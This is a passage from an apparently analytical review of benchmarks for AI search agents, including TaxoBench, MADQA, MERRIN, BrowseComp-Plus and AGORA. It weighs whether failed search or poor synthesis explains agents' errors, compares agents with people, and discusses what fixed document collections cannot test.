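To see whether the pattern holds outside the collection, Liu and Zhu ran four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions with a commercial web search service. No one has marked the evidence on the web, so a model judged whether each agent had gathered enough facts to answer. Failed searches accounted for 68% to 88% of the errors. A higher share than in the collection makes sense because the web is much larger, but part of the increase may come from the judge requiring more evidence than the students who marked the gold documents.

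### TaxoBench: finding papers and organising them

A BrowseComp question needs so little evidence that synthesis is rarely the hard part. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) requires much more synthesis. It uses 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, each of which sorts its papers into a tree of categories, and records where the experts who wrote them placed 3,815 papers, about 53 per survey. In one test, a research agent receives only the topic, finds the papers and builds its own tree. In the other, a model receives the experts' papers and only has to organise them. The agents search the live web, so only the list of papers they should find is fixed.

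The best of seven agents, o3, found 20.9% of the papers the experts had cited. Three newer agents in a later test found at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. A score of 100% is not a realistic expectation, because two good surveys of the same topic would cite somewhat different papers. However, in 119 of the 504 runs the agent found the survey whose reference list it was supposed to reproduce.

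Zhang and colleagues scored the trees with several measures, including the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares the model's grouping with the experts' by whether each pair of papers is in the same category. Random grouping scores 0 on average and identical grouping scores 100%. The best ARI was 4.1% when agents had to find the papers themselves and 34.9% when the models were given them.

The two scores come from different models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the 31-point gap isn't an exact measure of what poor search costs. But when Zhang and colleagues scored o3 only on the papers it had found, about 11 per survey, its ARI was 39.7%. The missing papers must therefore explain most of its low score. (These partial scores can't rank the agents, since a handful of papers is easier to sort. Doubao had the highest, 58.2%, and found fewer than two papers per survey.)

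It is harder to say whether 34.9% is a bad score. Two people who independently organised the papers from ten of the surveys agreed with each other less (22.9%) than the models agreed with the experts on those surveys (35.8%). There are many reasonable ways to group 50 papers, and the ARI scores don't show that people do it better than models.

Another measure compares the chain of categories above each paper. Models scored 28% to 30%, only slightly above the 27.5% scored by a tree with no organisation at all. Their scores were low mainly because their trees had only three to four levels, while the experts' averaged 4.9. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for depth, people led the models by 13 points and scored higher on all ten surveys. Even that lead depends more on the names of the categories than on where the papers were placed. Trees with the experts' category names but randomly shuffled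 papers scored 77%, far above any model.

Telling models to build deeper trees didn't help either. GPT-5 reached the experts' average depth, but two-thirds of its lowest-level categories then held a single paper, and its ARI fell from 29.0% to 14.7%. TaxoBench provides strong evidence that agents miss most of the papers experts would cite, but much weaker evidence that models organise papers badly.

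### People and agents with the same search tool

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares people and agents on a fixed collection of 800 PDF documents, such as financial reports, government records and menus. The benchmark, MADQA, has 2,250 human-written questions, 500 of them for testing. People and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each answered 82.2% correctly using the same BM25 search tool.

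People had about half of the questions right after a single query, while Gemini 3 Pro had about 12% and caught up by searching repeatedly. When a query failed, people quickly tried another approach, while agents often made small changes to the wording. People also used their effort more sensibly. The paper sorts questions by the number of steps taken and measures how far accuracy deviates from its average across that ordering. The deviation was 14.6 for people, 25.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and 52.6 for GPT-5, and a high figure usually means long searches that end in a wrong answer.

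People also solved 54 questions that Gemini 3 Pro missed, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 53 that people missed. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. At least one of the two was right on roughly 93% of the questions, but a team would score that well only if it knew which answer to trust each time.

The way the test questions were chosen complicates these comparisons. Of the benchmark's 500 questions, 100 were chosen because no current model could solve them. A model used in this selection could get at most 80% right, while people had no such limit. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly more than 80%, so it may not have been used, or the paper's correction for judging errors may have raised its score. If it was used, the tie understates its ability, and many of the 54 questions that only people solved may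 come from those 100. Models would also agree with one another more than with people simply because they all fail the same 100 questions.

When given the right pages, people answered 99.4% of the questions correctly. The paper attributes the gap of about 17 points to imperfect search, but its error analysis suggests that misreading also contributed. On the questions that the model solved and people didn't, 64% of the people's mistakes were errors of comprehension. Receiving the right pages evidently helped them read more carefully, just as supplied evidence may correct a model's reading errors.

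Of 3,273 wrong answers by agents with this search tool, 36% came from the wrong document, 23% from the wrong page of the right document, and 29% from the right page. In the other 13%, the agent declined to answer. Better models had a larger share of reading errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, ended up in the wrong document on 4.0% of the questions and misread the right page on 8.6%. Liu and Zhu found a different balance, probably because of the questions. Only 17% of MADQA's questions need more than one page, and the typical one took people two minutes.

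### Extra time on the open web

In *MERRIN*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) returned to the open web with 162 questions that require images, video or audio as well as text. They timed five students on 50 of the questions and compared them with an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The students and the agent both averaged about four minutes per question.

| | Right within five minutes | Right in the end | Gain in points |
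|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.2% | 71.4% | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools for all media | 34.0% | 40.1% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with its built-in search | 29.6% | 30.9% | 1.3 |

People gained more from extra time, which is consistent with agents that keep searching without getting closer to an answer. The agent ran about nine searches per question and people about three, but less than 2% of the pages the agent came across were among the marked sources, compared with 38% for people. However, people's gain amounts to only about six questions, so their true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. The agent's 6.1% is barely outside that range.

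*MERRIN* also has marked sources, so it allows an oracle test without a fixed collection. Adding links to these sources to the agent's search results raised its score from 40.1% to 43.4%. Removing the other results raised it to 45.5%, and giving the model the pages, images and videos directly raised it to 47.7%. Perfect search therefore added less than eight points, compared with 58 for GPT-4.1 on BrowseComp-Plus. Even with the right video, a model can still miscount what happens in it. Whether search or synthesis limits performance more depends on the questions, so a result from one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

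### What a fixed collection costs

A frozen collection can't test whether an agent would find last week's news or notice that a page is out of date. Freezing can keep pages with leaked answers out of reach, but it can't stop models from answering from memory. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions in CMASS closed-book, and 85.0% with search. On the DeepSearchQA questions, it gave the full correct answer 90.1% of the time, although its searches had returned support for only 75.7% of the facts involved. It must have supplied some of the other facts from memory or inference.

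Many questions are dropped when a benchmark is moved to a fixed collection. BrowseComp-Plus dropped those for which o3 couldn't find the evidence even when it had the answer, and these were probably among the hardest. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues required support for every clue and a search for rival answers, and kept only 80 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions and 71 of DeepSearchQA's 900. They changed more than half of the questions they kept, for example by removing a clue.

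The marking of gold documents is never complete. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* found gold documents in BrowseComp-Plus that don't contain the answer. The opposite mistake, an unmarked document that does contain it, is harder to spot. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) studied conversational searches that the marking wrongly counted as misses. With one strong search method, 41% of these searches had returned a document that contained an answer but was in the collection as a misleading document for the same question. BrowseComp-Plus's misleading documents were collected in a similar way, from search results for parts of each question. If an agent reads an unmarked document that contains the answer and still answers wrongly, the error is counted as a failed search even though the synthesis was at fault. This is probably rare in BrowseComp-Plus, because agents without a gold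 document were right only 2.2% of the time.

Searching 100,000 documents is also much easier than searching the web. BrowseComp-Plus tests whether this matters by adding about 9.7 million web pages, which makes the collection almost 100 times larger (the paper says 10 times). It concludes that the comparisons between search engines and between models stayed the same. Qwen3 did stay ahead of BM25, but with one of the two models tested, its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The two models also swapped places when they used BM25, although less than a point separated them both before and after the pages were added. Both models ran fewer than two searches per question on average, so the test is weak evidence about agents that run 20.

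ClimbMix answers this objection better because it is about 5,500 times the size of the BrowseComp-Plus collection and nobody built it around the questions. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on both collections and on a copy of English Wikipedia, which can show whether a method that works on a small collection still works on a large one. But marking documents gets harder as a collection grows. The 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions have about 143 marked documents each in ClimbMix, many of them copies of one another, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge that they missed others. They found candidates partly by pooling documents that the three models they tested had retrieved, which favours those models over later ones that find different documents.

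A closed collection is the realistic setting for some kinds of work, such as an analyst's search of a company's files. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds eight such archives from 9,664 workplace documents. Each of its 362 questions asks for a single number, so a program can grade the answers without a model judge. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 59.4% correctly. It came first on the business archive with 72% but fourth on the finance archive with 41%.
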